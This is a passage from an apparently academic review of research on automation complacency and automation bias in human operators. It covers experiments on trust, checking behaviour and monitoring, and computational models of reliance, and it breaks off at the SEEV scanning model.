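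Before a fault occurred, people who had experienced missed alarms opened an average of 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of the first group (probably two of 11 people) failed to respond in time, compared with 80% of the second (probably eight of ten). But the groups did not differ in how thoroughly they checked diagnoses, opening about 60% of the relevant readings on average. Almost equal numbers from each group followed the wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants in all.

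People's checking of diagnoses did change in the wrong-diagnosis experiment, so the missed-alarm result is unlikely to mean only that such checking is hard to change. In an exploratory analysis, Bahner and colleagues also found no increase in monitoring between alarms after wrong diagnoses. Each kind of failure seems to have increased only the kind of checking that would have caught it.

### One level of trust or several

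The missed-alarm experiment contradicts the idea that people have a single level of trust in the aid, which any failure would lower, making them check everything more. The aid had missed two faults in the test for every participant before it gave the wrong diagnosis. Anyone whose general trust had collapsed should have been on guard, yet 17 of the 23 people in the analysis (74%) accepted the diagnosis, which is more striking evidence than the comparison between groups. Some of the 17 might have misdiagnosed that fault without an aid too, since the experiment had no group working by hand.

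Lee and See's idea of functional specificity fits better. An operator can distrust the alarm and still trust the diagnoses. The formula for updating trust would then have a separate value of T for each function, and a missed alarm would lower only the alarm's value. Bahner and colleagues noted the conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between functions of the same component. The results may differ because Muir and Moray's operators rated their trust, while Bahner and colleagues counted mouse clicks and did not ask about trust. Distrust of one function might lower people's trust ratings for other functions without changing what they check.

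Alternatively, trust may have had little to do with it. The training gave people practice in finding faults without an alarm and feedback on how well they did, so they may simply have learned to check the readings when no alarm sounded. To separate the effects of practice and distrust, an experimenter could give another group the same practice and feedback with the alarm switched off, so that they never saw it fail.

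Each group had about a dozen people, so either experiment could have missed a moderate increase in the other kind of checking. The results are evidence against a single level of trust that controls all checking equally, but they don't rule out some general trust alongside trust in particular functions.

### Good and bad experience compared

Manzey and colleagues also compared good and bad experience in their second experiment, in which they questioned 88 students about what they had seen. The aid gave two of the four groups of 22 a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid was then right either five or 20 times before the wrong diagnosis at the end. The experimenters told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks so that nobody could anticipate the final failure, but the sessions actually had one or four.

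The students in the longer sessions rated their trust in the aid before every block and at the end. The trust question was one of 18, which made its purpose harder to guess. Trust changed much as the feedback loops predict. Among students who had seen no failure, it rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the failure at the end. Among students who saw a failure at the start, trust fell sharply and recovered slowly. Manzey and colleagues estimated that recovery took about 20 correct diagnoses, although the last rating before the final failure came after only 15.

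This recovery is much slower than in the earlier example of the updating formula, where five successes made up for one failure. For recovery to take 20 successes, a failure would have to count about four times as much as a success, with each success moving trust about a twentieth of the remaining distance and each failure still moving it a fifth.

Reichenbach and colleagues reported that students in the longer sessions who had experienced an early failure of the aid completed 97.4% of the steps needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Checking did not change reliably from block to block in either group, and the gap between them remained.

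The correction loop does well here, since one failure had a lasting effect. Learned carelessness does badly, because it predicts that checking should fall as successes accumulate. The log of opened readings could have hidden a decline if students kept clicking but paid less attention to what they saw. In that case, however, more of them should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 successes than after five, and the numbers do not show this:

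| Earlier experience | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| A failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An early failure reduced commission errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. This difference only just passes the usual statistical test, since a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time if the early failure had no effect. The comparison between five and 20 successes is even less precise. Among students with no earlier failure, the results are compatible with anything from a large decrease in commission errors after the longer run to an increase of about ten percentage points.

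People may have kept checking because they now knew that the aid could misdiagnose a fault, and they would still know this after later successes. Their trust ratings might have reflected how well the aid had worked recently. Students who began the session by checking everything may also have continued out of habit. Slides from an event at the US National Academies warn that trust in automation often correlates only weakly with dependence on it, and that trust should not be used as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

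In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, success may have reduced checking, but only of the unnecessary readings, so the reduction made little difference to safety.

All of this happened within about two hours of using the aid. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop at work. If checking fell by half a percentage point with every 20 correct diagnoses, nobody would notice the decline in a session of this length, but after 1,000 diagnoses checking would have dropped from 92% to 67%. The failure rate of very reliable equipment would also be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. At ten faults an hour, as in this experiment, an aid that was wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses would fail on average once in 100 hours.

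### The first failure

The correction loop also implies a first-failure effect, in which people cope worse with the first automation failure they meet than with later ones. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found this effect in a 2007 study of aids for military command decisions, but other researchers have not found it consistently. According to Manzey and colleagues, wrong advice in the 2007 study did the most harm when the aid recommended a single best decision.

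In the missed-alarm experiment, omission errors among people who had only heard the warning fell from 80% at the first missed alarm to 22% at the next. The later fault does not seem to have been easier to notice, because people trained with missed alarms had an error rate of 18% both times. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from experiencing the first failure. However, the numbers are small, with about eight out of ten people making the error the first time and about two out of nine the second.

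The findings may be inconsistent partly because many experiments average over several failures. If 80% of people miss the first failure and 20% miss each of the next nine, the average is 26%, which hides the high miss rate on the first. Failures during practice can also hide the effect, because people have then already experienced a failure before the test begins.

The 1993 monitoring experiments raise a more serious problem for the correction loop. People using constant-reliability automation noticed about a third of its failures, which gave them regular evidence that it was fallible, yet they kept missing most failures. The ones they noticed may have been too routine to make them check more. Failures occurred at a steady rate and caused no extra work, because the computer reset the gauge. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, a wrong repair meant more manual control.

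If this explanation is right, discovering a failure increases checking only if the failure is surprising or has serious consequences. Parasuraman and Manzey's model does not specify how surprising the failure or how serious the consequences must be. Experimenters could find out by giving people the same number of failures but varying how much extra work each one caused.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

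A decision aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Earlier comparisons of the two had confounded the kind of failure with how much people expected it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared them at the aid's first failure. Participants ran a simulated process control task. After several trials of correct advice, one group received no advice and another received wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

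While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong or missing advice had the opposite effects, and wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Wickens and colleagues attributed the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

Reduced attention could explain both results. An operator who has stopped following the system will be badly prepared whether the advice is missing or wrong. When it is missing, she can see that she has to find the answer herself. She loses time because she starts looking through the readings late, but she may still reach the right diagnosis. When the advice is wrong, she has no such warning and can accept the answer without looking at the readings.

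The results also fit an explanation with two mechanisms, inattention and discounting. Wrong advice can lead to both, but discounting cannot happen without advice. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare people who opened the same readings and took them in. If inattention were the only problem, these people should do equally well whether the advice was wrong or missing. If those given wrong advice still did worse, discounting or a similar error of judgement must also play a part.

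Slower diagnosis after the aid disappears is also weak evidence of complacency, because finding a fault without help takes longer than confirming a suggestion, even for someone who has been paying full attention. The fairest comparison is with the control group, which had always worked without the aid. If people who lost the aid were slower than the controls on the same fault, the cause could be complacency, but it could also be surprise or lack of practice.

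### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", yet people check more after experiencing failures in training. Distinguishing warnings from experience resolves much of this apparent conflict. In the missed-alarm experiment, everyone received the warning, and most of those who received only the warning still missed the first failure.

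Like the instructions in Skitka's second experiment, experiencing failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis accepted another one. On each fault that the automation missed in the test, about two of the 11 people trained with missed alarms overlooked the fault too. So the review's claim is correct only if "prevented" means eliminated.

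The benefit also depends on which failures the training includes. Bahner and colleagues recommended that trainees experience failures of every important function. If a hospital trained nurses only with missed alarms, they might watch patients more closely but be no more careful about the doses a computer recommends.

Training of this kind can also encourage too much checking. The aid in the missed-alarm experiment missed 20% of the training faults, far more than most workplaces would accept. In the earlier points example, checking was worthwhile only when the chance of failure was above 2%. Someone who left training expecting failures 20% of the time would check constantly, even if the real equipment failed only once in 1,000 uses. Trainers could tell people the true rate, but it is unclear whether they would then keep the habit of checking.

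## Studies that measure trust and attention in the same people

In the experiments by Manzey's group, students' trust in a diagnostic aid rose with its successes and fell after its failures, but how much they checked the aid did not reliably change with their trust. This result fits poorly with accounts in which trust determines attention. Such accounts usually assume that reliable automation raises trust, that higher trust reduces attention to the underlying information, and that reduced attention makes failures harder to notice. To test this causal chain, researchers have to measure trust and attention in the same people and work out which affects the other.

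### What a mediation analysis can show

A mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Suppose experimenters give some operators an aid that is right 60% of the time and others an aid that is right 90% of the time. Operators with the better aid look at the raw readings 22 times in ten minutes, compared with 30 times for the others, and rate their trust in it 20 points higher on a 100-point scale. Among operators with the same aid, each extra point of trust is associated with 0.3 fewer looks.

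The 20-point difference in trust then accounts for six of the eight lost looks (20 × 0.3). The remaining two are the direct effect, which the trust ratings do not explain. If each lost look lowers detection by two percentage points, the effect of reliability through trust and attention lowers detection by 12 percentage points. If reliability affected attention but trust did not, the 0.3 would be close to zero and nearly all eight lost looks would count as a direct effect.

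Because the experimenters assigned the aids at random, they can conclude that reliability caused the differences between the two groups. The 0.3 does not establish that trust affected attention, because they did not control how much each person trusted the aid. The same figure could arise if operators who looked less missed more failures and therefore trusted the aid more. It could also arise if bored operators looked less and gave generous ratings to finish the questionnaire quickly, in which case neither trust nor attention affected the other.

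To separate these possibilities, experimenters would have to change trust and attention independently. They could give everyone the same aid, but tell some people that earlier users had praised it and others that earlier users had complained. If those who heard the praise trusted the aid more and looked at the readings less, trust would be a likely cause, although the description might also have directly affected how much they looked. To test whether attention affects trust, experimenters could cover the readings for part of the session and measure how people's trust changed.

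A study can't test how trust relates to attention if it uses attention as its measure of trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that some researchers treat frequent looks at the automation or its raw data as a sign of low trust. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), for example, infers "system-wide trust" partly from how 96 people divided their gaze about equally among three displays of differing reliability. They may have trusted all three equally, or they may have scanned them out of habit.

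### Early results

Muir and Moray, and Lee in his dissertation, found that operators of simulated plants watched automation less when they trusted it. Experiments that measured both trust and the detection of automation failures gave less consistent results. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people did not trust the automation more in the conditions where they detected fewer of its failures. If trust had caused the poorer detection, it should have been higher in those conditions.

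Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found, as expected, that more trusting people detected fewer failures, but only after pooling two experiments. Pooling makes a weak relation easier to detect, but it can also produce a relation that exists in neither experiment. For example, if one experiment had more trustworthy automation and a harder monitoring task, its participants would tend to trust more and detect fewer failures than those in the other. The pooled data would then suggest that trusting people detect fewer failures, even if trust and detection were unrelated within each experiment. Comparing each person only with others in the same experiment avoids this problem.

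*Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) describes an experiment with three 30-minute trials, using automation that was either 50% or 90% reliable. People monitored worse with the more reliable automation, but trust "appeared to have little impact". People may simply have learned how often checking was worthwhile, since there are five times as many failures to find at 50% reliability as at 90%. A noisy trust questionnaire could also have hidden an effect of trust.

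The evidence on complacency potential is even harder to interpret, because two reviews report opposite results from the 1993 research by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. In Lee and See's figures, people with high complacency potential detected far more failures than people with low potential. Parasuraman and Manzey report a correlation of −.42 between complacency potential and detection, which means that people with higher scores detected fewer failures.

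Both reports could be accurate if they describe different groups of participants. Lee and See's figures apply only to people whose automation had constant reliability. Alternatively, one review might have reversed the labels of the two groups. If the negative correlation is correct, the scale measures what its name suggests, and Lee and See's speculation that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust loses its support. Even then, complacency potential would account for only about 18% of the variance in detection.

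### When trust should affect behaviour

Later accounts treat trust as more important in some situations than in others. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, which Patton summarises, divides trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation and varies with age and culture. Situational trust depends on the task, its risks, and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. A nurse might be wary of machines in general, trust an infusion pump more during a quiet shift than a busy one, and lose her trust in it after a false alarm.

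Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust is less closely related to reliance when people cannot judge how much the automation helps them, or when they have little choice about using it. These conditions are common where researchers study complacency. For example, a control room operator usually has to leave the automation on, and she cannot easily tell how much it helps while nothing is going wrong. If Hoff and Bashir are right, her trust should predict her behaviour fairly poorly.

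Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust explains behaviour only when a person faces an obvious choice and something is at risk. They tested this with 88 people who performed a flight task while a signalling system helped them with a second task. Each person used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. For some people its errors were mainly false alarms, and for others mainly misses. They also divided participants into high-risk and low-risk groups.

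False alarms changed how readily people complied with signals but not how much they relied on the absence of a signal, while misses changed reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the statistical evidence suggested that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

The condition about choice may explain this result. A person who receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, and her trust in the system can affect that decision. When the system is silent, nothing prompts her to decide, so how often she checks may depend more on habit and her other work. Complacency concerns what people do while the system is silent, so the result suggests that trust affects complacency less than it affects whether people follow alarms.

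Chancey and Handley's analysis of the different bases of trust complicates that conclusion. They found that trust in how the system worked played a mediating role for reliance, and purpose-based trust did so for compliance, but both only in the high-risk group. Trust may therefore affect attention to a silent system when a mistake would have serious consequences. They analysed people's responses to the system, so the experiment does not show whether trust changed where anyone looked.

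### Busy people who trust less and look less

In the same kind of multitasking simulation, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018, *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*) recorded the eye movements of people doing a manual tracking task while monitoring gauges with the help of an imperfect signalling system. When the tracking task was harder, people looked less at the monitoring task. They also trusted the signalling system less, even though it was just as reliable.

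Trust mediated the effect of tracking difficulty on attention in one experiment, but a second experiment did not replicate this. The mediation in the first experiment was also in the opposite direction from complacency. People who became busier trusted the system less and looked less, whereas a complacent operator looks less because she trusts the system more.

The way researchers measure attention may explain part of this. In two later experiments with closely related tasks, Tetsuya Sato and colleagues measured gaze on the whole monitoring display, which contained both the gauges and the lights of the signalling system. An operator who distrusts the lights might look at them less and check the gauges more, so her total time looking at the display could stay the same. To test whether trust reduces checking, researchers would need to record gaze on the gauges and the lights separately.

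In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) suspected that busy people had neglected the monitoring task because doing it badly had no consequences. They told half of their participants, falsely, that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment. Those participants rated the risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 for the others. The analysis included 38 people.

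The experiment did not replicate the overall drop in trust under a harder tracking task. The effect of difficulty depended on risk. Performance-based trust fell from 46.3 to 42.8 in the low-risk group and rose from 45.2 to 48.5 in the high-risk group, on a scale from 5 to 60. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and one without it. A value of 1 favours neither model, and values above 3 conventionally count as substantial evidence. The difference between the groups' responses to difficulty had a Bayes factor of 4.6, but the rise in the high-risk group had one of only 1.9, so the article's title overstates the evidence.

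Trust changed in this experiment without any measurable change in how long people looked at the monitoring display, which seems to count against a close link between trust and attention. However, people did not report a higher workload with the harder tracking task, and each group had only 19 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in attention. People did look back from the monitoring display to the tracking task slightly more often when tracking was harder.

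*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) varied people's priorities as well as their workload. Participants did the tracking task, monitored the gauges and managed fuel. Half had to track better than they had in practice, and the other half could let their tracking get worse. Each person worked for 20 minutes with easy tracking and 20 minutes with hard tracking. The analysis included 34 of the 40 people recruited.

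Priority and difficulty both drew attention away from the gauges, but only difficulty clearly affected trust:

| Change | Share of time looking at the monitoring display | Average performance-based trust (5 to 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking became harder | Fell from 13% to 11% | Fell from 44.2 to 41.6 |
| Tracking had higher priority | Fell from 14% to 10% | Almost the same, 43.0 and 42.8 |

Sato and colleagues suggested that busy people trust the signalling system less because they see too little of its behaviour to judge it properly. If so, giving priority to tracking should also have lowered trust, because it reduced looking at the system at least as much as being busy did. Average trust ratings hardly differed, but the comparison was between two separate groups of 17 people, and its Bayes factor was too close to 1 to rule out an effect.

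Harder tracking lowered trust from 45.5 to 40.4 among people who could let their tracking slip, but left it at 42.8 among people who had to prioritise tracking. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They found no substantial evidence that difficulty affected the two groups' gaze differently, so something other than time spent looking at the display may have lowered trust, such as frustration with the harder session. People rated their trust after each session, when they already knew how it had gone.

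It is also unclear why seeing less of a machine should lower trust in it. Under the formula for updating trust, seeing less can lower or raise trust, depending on where trust starts. Suppose an operator ignores any event she does not see, and each event she does see moves her trust a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0. If the machine is right 70% of the time, her average trust will approach 0.70 as she sees more events. If she starts at 0.50, her trust will average about 0.60 after three observed events and 0.68 after ten, so looking less leaves her less trusting. Looking less has the opposite effect if she starts at 0.90, because the averages are then about 0.80 and 0.72.

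Lee and See's cycle of growing trust instead assumes that people count the failures they miss as successes. If so, looking less would raise trust whatever its starting level. Experimenters could decide between these possibilities by measuring trust before the session, varying how many events people see, and asking afterwards how many errors they think the system made.

In both experiments by Sato's group, the signalling system gave false alarms but always lit up when a gauge went out of range, so the experiments could not test whether people miss failures that the automation doesn't signal. In the 2022 experiment, hard tracking made people respond more slowly and less accurately to real warnings, raising the error rate from 6% to 9%, but these were failures to respond correctly to an alert. The experiments provide useful evidence about how workload affects trust and gaze, but little about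 whether trust causes complacency.

### Drivers and their choice of other tasks

In most laboratory simulations the experimenter assigns the other tasks, but a driver in an automated car can choose whether to read a message or watch the road. Trust might then affect attention indirectly, because a driver who trusts the car is more willing to take up another task.

In line with this idea, *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) reports that drivers with higher trust looked at displays inside the vehicle more often and for longer, and were quicker to look at areas around a tablet. The relationship was clearest when the car was driving itself and when control was passing between car and driver. The researchers suggested that very high trust may reduce attention to the displays that matter most for monitoring.

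A driver who spends more time looking at displays inside the vehicle might be watching a film or checking a screen that shows whether the car has detected the lorry ahead, so longer gaze time is not always a sign of complacency. To interpret her gaze, researchers need a normative standard for which areas she should look at in each mode and how often. A two-second look at a tablet may be harmless on an empty road but far too long just before she has to take over.

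The direction of cause is again uncertain because the evidence linking trust to gaze is correlational. Drivers who spend more time on the tablet may see fewer of the car's small mistakes and therefore trust it more. Giving every driver the same message to read would show whether trust still affects attention when drivers can't choose whether to do the other task. If the effect disappeared, trust would matter mainly because it influences what people choose to do while the car drives.

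### What a weak correlation means

Patton averaged the correlations between trust ratings and dependence (using automation or agreeing with it). The weighted average was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. The average may be slightly too high, because one of the articles reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the nonsignificant correlation between trust and compliance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also called the average correlation across people "quite low".

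These figures are not direct evidence about complacency, because Patton treated looking at the automation or its data as a separate kind of dependence and left it out of the average. But they weaken the common assumption that people who report high trust will also depend heavily on the automation.

Measurement error can make a correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measure is its consistency, which is unrelated to the reliability of the automation. If a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70 and a measure of checking has a reliability of 0.50, the largest correlation researchers can expect to observe is the square root of 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.30. A researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that trust explains 9% of the variance in checking when it explains 25%.

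A reliability of 0.50 for a measure of checking is plausible when people face only a few failures. If an experiment has a single failure, a careful operator who happens to be looking elsewhere when it occurs gets the same score as a careless one. Eye tracking over a long session should be more reliable, if the recorded areas separate checking from other looking.

Measurement error probably cannot explain all of Patton's result, however. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of about .25, which still explains only about 6% of the variance. For a true correlation of .50 to appear as .15, both measures would need a reliability of about .30 and would be nearly useless for comparing people.

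The choice of questionnaire can matter as much as its consistency, because it can determine whether a study finds a change in trust. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 measures of trust. In the 2022 experiment by Sato's group, hard tracking lowered trust scores on a questionnaire based on Lee and See's three bases of trust, but had no clear effect on scores from another common questionnaire, which includes items such as whether the system is deceptive.

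Poor measurement also distorts mediation analyses. In the example of the two aids, a trust rating with a reliability of 0.70 among people using the same aid would reduce the apparent effect of each point of trust from 0.3 to 0.21 looks. Trust would seem to account for 4.2 of the eight lost looks instead of six, and the difference of 1.8 looks would appear as a direct effect of the aid's reliability. A finding that trust "does not mediate" an effect is more convincing when researchers also report how consistent their trust measure was.

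A correlation across people can also differ from the relationship within each person. Suppose one operator's trust rises from 40 to 60, and the share of diagnoses she checks falls from 70% to 60%. A second, more conscientious operator's trust rises from 60 to 80, and her checking falls from 80% to 70%. Each checks less as her trust grows, but the more trusting operator checks more on average, so comparing the two would suggest that trust increases checking. The feedback loops in Parasuraman and Manzey's model concern changes within a person, so a weak correlation across people does not refute them.

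Patton and Wickens report that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Yet people who trusted the automation more than others did not necessarily depend on it more, so the two comparisons should be kept apart. These results could mean that reliability increases dependence partly by increasing trust, while other factors limit dependence. They could equally mean that reliability affects trust and dependence separately.

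Lee and Moray's experiments suggested that self-confidence could limit how much people depend on automation. Patton found that automation use was related to the difference between trust and self-confidence in a warehouse management task and in two experiments on detecting hostile ships, a relationship that correlating use with trust alone would miss.

Small samples are also a problem. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) compared self-reported trust with actual automation use among 17 military aviators in a simulated multitasking environment. In any study of 17 people, a correlation of .15 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.36 to .59, which is consistent with anything from a moderate inverse relation to a strong positive one. But each aviator completed four trials, and repeated measurements can show whether a person's behaviour changes as their trust changes.

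If the measures are consistent, the sample is large and people differ widely in their trust, a weak correlation between trust and checking would refute the claim that trust is the main reason some people check less than others. It would also show that an employer cannot use a trust questionnaire to identify which operators have stopped checking. Trust could still be one of several causes. The correlation would not show that competing tasks are responsible, since testing that requires an experiment that varies those tasks.

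Trust can affect checking only when people are also able to check. A lawyer who asks a language-model assistant to summarise a contract can compare the summary with the contract. If she asks about foreign law and has no access to the statutes, she may distrust the answer but have nothing to compare it with. Among users in that position, trust and checking would be unrelated. Studies of such assistants therefore need to establish what sources people had, and whether they knew enough to use them, before treating an unchecked answer as a sign of trust or inattention.

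## Computational models of reliance and monitoring

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model predicts that an operator will check a reliable aid less as its successes accumulate, but not how much less or how soon. A computational model replaces the arrows in a diagram like theirs with equations or a program. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) call a model descriptive if it gives only a qualitative account of people's behaviour, and computational if it makes quantitative predictions.

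Suppose that, in a model, the share of diagnoses operators check falls by the same proportion every ten minutes. If operators check every diagnosis at the start and 70% ten minutes later, that proportion is 30%, so the model predicts 49% after 20 minutes and 34% after 30. If operators are still checking 65% after 30 minutes, the model is wrong, whereas the 2010 diagram would fit either result. Numerical predictions also let researchers compare a model that includes trust with one that leaves it out.

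### A network that learns when to respond

In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) argued that researchers knew a good deal about when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but had no strong psychological theory of it. They proposed a connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The model reproduced the decline in monitoring under automation, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator.

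A much simpler network than theirs, used here only as an illustration, shows how learning can produce the basic decline and the benefit of returning control. One unit becomes active when a gauge pointer shifts. Its connection to a response unit has a strength, w, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the operator responds. Whenever the automation fixes a malfunction, she learns that she did not need to respond, and w moves one twentieth of the way towards 0. Whenever a malfunction is left to her, w moves one twentieth of the way towards 1, assuming she finds out about any she missed.

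In the 1993 monitoring task, 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the more reliable constant automation detected 14 of them. If manual practice leaves w at 1, half an hour with this automation lowers it to about 0.20 on average. Ten minutes of manual control then raise it to 0.65. Ten minutes after the automation resumes, w is still 0.36, compared with 0.14 if the operator had never taken over. The network has no variable for trust and learns only what to do when a pointer shifts.

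The effects of variable reliability and task complexity are harder to reproduce. In the simple network, w follows the average share of malfunctions left to the operator, so the network predicts that people with variable automation will detect more failures than people with highly reliable constant automation, but fewer than people with less reliable constant automation. In the experiments, they detected far more than either group. The simple network also predicts complacency when monitoring is the only task, but people in that condition detected nearly every failure. Matching this result would require some form of competition between tasks. Reproducing all four effects in one model, as Farrell and Lewandowsky did, is therefore much stronger evidence than reproducing the basic decline.

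All four effects concern how well people monitor, not their opinion of the automation. Gao and Lee cited predicting trust and self-confidence as an advantage of their own model over the network. If the network can reproduce the main monitoring results without predicting trust, those results are weak evidence that trust is necessary.

A single mechanism is still not enough, because even the simple network needs competition as well as learning. Someone could also object that a low w is just high trust, since both develop when automation is reliable. The distinction would matter only if the model also had to predict trust ratings or whether the operator will switch the automation off.

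Gao and Lee grouped Farrell and Lewandowsky's network with "black-box" approaches, which train a network on existing data and focus on inputs and outputs rather than the process that connects them. This criticism is less fair to a network that learns from the same events as the operator, because the way the network learns is then a claim about how the operator learns.

### Gao and Lee's model of switching

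Gao and Lee's model of the choice between automatic and manual control extends decision field theory. In that theory, people deliberate by attending to one possible event after another. Each event they consider shifts their preference, and they decide when the preference passes a threshold.

In Gao and Lee's example, if the automation has a fault, an operator loses 500 points by using it and gains 200 by working by hand. If a fault affects manual control, she gains 500 points by using the automation and loses 200 by working by hand. Her preference moves by the difference, 700 points, towards manual control while she thinks about a fault in the automation, and towards the automation while she thinks about a fault in manual control. If she gives 60% of her attention to the first possibility and 40% to the second, her preference moves an average of 140 points towards manual control at each step.

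The original theory covers a single decision. Gao and Lee linked a series of decisions by letting the operator's experience after each one change her belief, B, about what the automation can do:

B(next) = B + (C − B) / b₁, if she can observe the automation's capability

B(next) = B + (B₀ − B) / b₀, if she cannot

C is the automation's actual capability and B₀ is her initial belief. A larger b₁ represents a less transparent display, from which she learns more slowly. Under the second equation, an operator who cannot observe the automation gradually returns to her initial belief, at a speed set by b₀. Trust, T, then follows belief:

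T(next) = (1 − s) × T + s × B(next) + random variation

Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about her own manual capability in the same way. Her preference for automation is her trust in it minus her self-confidence. She switches to manual control when this preference falls below −θ, and back to automatic control when it rises above θ.

The equations predict inertia, a delay between a change in the automation and a change in its use. The delay arises because the operator's belief lags behind the automation's capability, her trust lags behind her belief, and her behaviour changes only when the difference between her trust and self-confidence exceeds a threshold. The following example takes b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 from one of Gao and Lee's simulations and omits random variation. An operator's self-confidence stays at 0.70, and her belief and trust both start at 1. A fault then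 lowers the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. Over the next four steps, her trust falls to 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. It drops below her self-confidence at the second step, but the difference does not exceed the threshold until the fourth, when she takes over. If the automation recovers at that point and she can see that it has, she takes another seven steps to return to it.

Gao and Lee compared 100 simulated operators with 24 real ones. The real operators had run a simulated juice pasteuriser while hearing either sounds that reflected the state of the plant or uninformative noise. Faults affected the automatic controls at some times and manual control at others. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control.

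Changing one parameter at a time shows which parts of the model these data support. In the condition with the best fit, 79%, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%, and a threshold so high that operators never switched reduced it to 4%. But setting s to 1, which makes trust follow belief without delay, reduced it only to 77%, and making the display perfectly transparent raised it to 80%. The data therefore strongly support a reluctance to switch, but provide little evidence on whether trust has inertia of its own.

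Trust ratings are better evidence for that part of the model. In the same condition, the simulated ratings correlated at 0.90 with six operators' average trust and at 0.86 with their average self-confidence. The correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47 when operators heard noise and manual faults came first, largely because one person reacted very differently from the others.

Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to these data, so the percentages measure how well the model describes these results, not how well it would predict new ones. They acknowledged that a good fit is not enough and called for data from a wider range of tasks. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* has a similar limitation, since it presents its baseline simulation of reliance beside the human data used to develop it.

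The model does not yet explain complacency, because the operator never decides whether to look at information about the automation. The information is either available to her or not. Gao and Lee mention her changing attention only as one source of the random variation in trust. One way to add monitoring would be to make b₁ grow with trust, so that an operator who trusts the automation more looks at it less and learns about it more slowly. The revised model would predict that, after faults of equal size, operators who started with more trust change their beliefs more slowly. With a fixed b₁, the size of the fault and the gap between belief and capability determine the change, regardless of trust.

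### How people learn an aid's reliability

The belief equation assumes that people learn at a constant rate. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption against several others, using the judgements of 240 students from three earlier experiments. The students classified ships, saw an automated recommendation, and then learned the right answer. After each ship, they estimated the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. In most conditions, the automation's reliability changed without warning.

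The researchers fitted seven models to each student's series of estimates. A Bayesian model weighted all past experiences equally. A standard delta rule, like the simple trust formula, moved the estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest error. A "two-kernel" delta rule ran a slow and a fast learner, using the slow estimate by default and the fast one when recent errors were large. Three models based the estimate on samples from memory. In the last model, people kept their estimate until it seemed wrong and then could change it abruptly.

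The two-kernel rule did best overall. Suppose the slow learner moves 5% of the way towards each new result, the fast learner moves 40%, and both start at 0.90. After three wrong classifications in a row, the slow estimate is 0.77 and the fast one is 0.19. A person who switches between them can ignore an isolated error and still react quickly to a real change. The Bayesian model cannot explain why the latest results influenced the students' estimates so much.

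The best model differed considerably from person to person, so a single learning rule may describe a group well but many of its members badly. The students also received feedback on every classification, so they could not miss an error by failing to look. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues describe judged reliability as a particularly important part of trust, but it can be modelled without the other parts. Whether judged reliability is enough to explain monitoring depends on how it affects where people look.

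### Predicting where people look

SEEV, a model of visual scanning by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, takes its name from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly a display catches the eye. Effort is the work of moving one's gaze to it, expectancy is how often it is likely to show something new, and value is how much that information matters. In one common version, the attraction of a display is:

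attraction = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

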